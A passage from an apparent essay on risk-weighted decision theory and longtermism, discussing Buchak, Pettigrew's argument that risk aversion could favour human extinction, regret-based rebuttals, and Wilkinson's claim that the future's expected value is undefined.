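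Waiting scores worse because it adds a middle outcome, two empty planets, that cuts the weight on utopia by 75% but the weight on dystopia by only 46%. But someone who considers the gamble unacceptable should presumably welcome a chance to prevent it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is reason enough to abandon the rule.

Pettigrew himself once argued against risk-weighting. *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2020) responds to separate criticisms by him and Rachael Briggs, who both held that only people who maximize expected utility are rational. Pettigrew also argued that expected utility theory can capture the preferences that Buchak's rule describes. Mogensen mentions a common attempt to do this, which counts feelings such as regret as part of the outcome. Losing a gamble may be worse if you could have had a guaranteed million dollars instead. If regret fully explains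 people's caution, a total utilitarian can add it to the other suffering and still maximize expected value. Regret would have to make the miserable future about 100 times worse to change the result in Pettigrew's model.

The case for risk-weighting rests largely on ordinary judgments, such as the one about the birdwatcher. Most people would probably also judge it wrong to end humanity to avoid a 1 in 10 million chance of misery when great happiness is a hundred times more likely. That is some evidence against the rule, but the same people may reject the total view, so the judgment doesn't show which premise is wrong.

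Maximizing expected value may not be a safe alternative. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that the expected value of humanity's future is undefined on our evidence, because the probabilities of extreme outcomes are not small enough to offset their size, so the average doesn't converge. He proposes an extension of expected value theory that would rescue the case for longtermism, but he also sees the problem as an argument for risk aversion in moral decisions.
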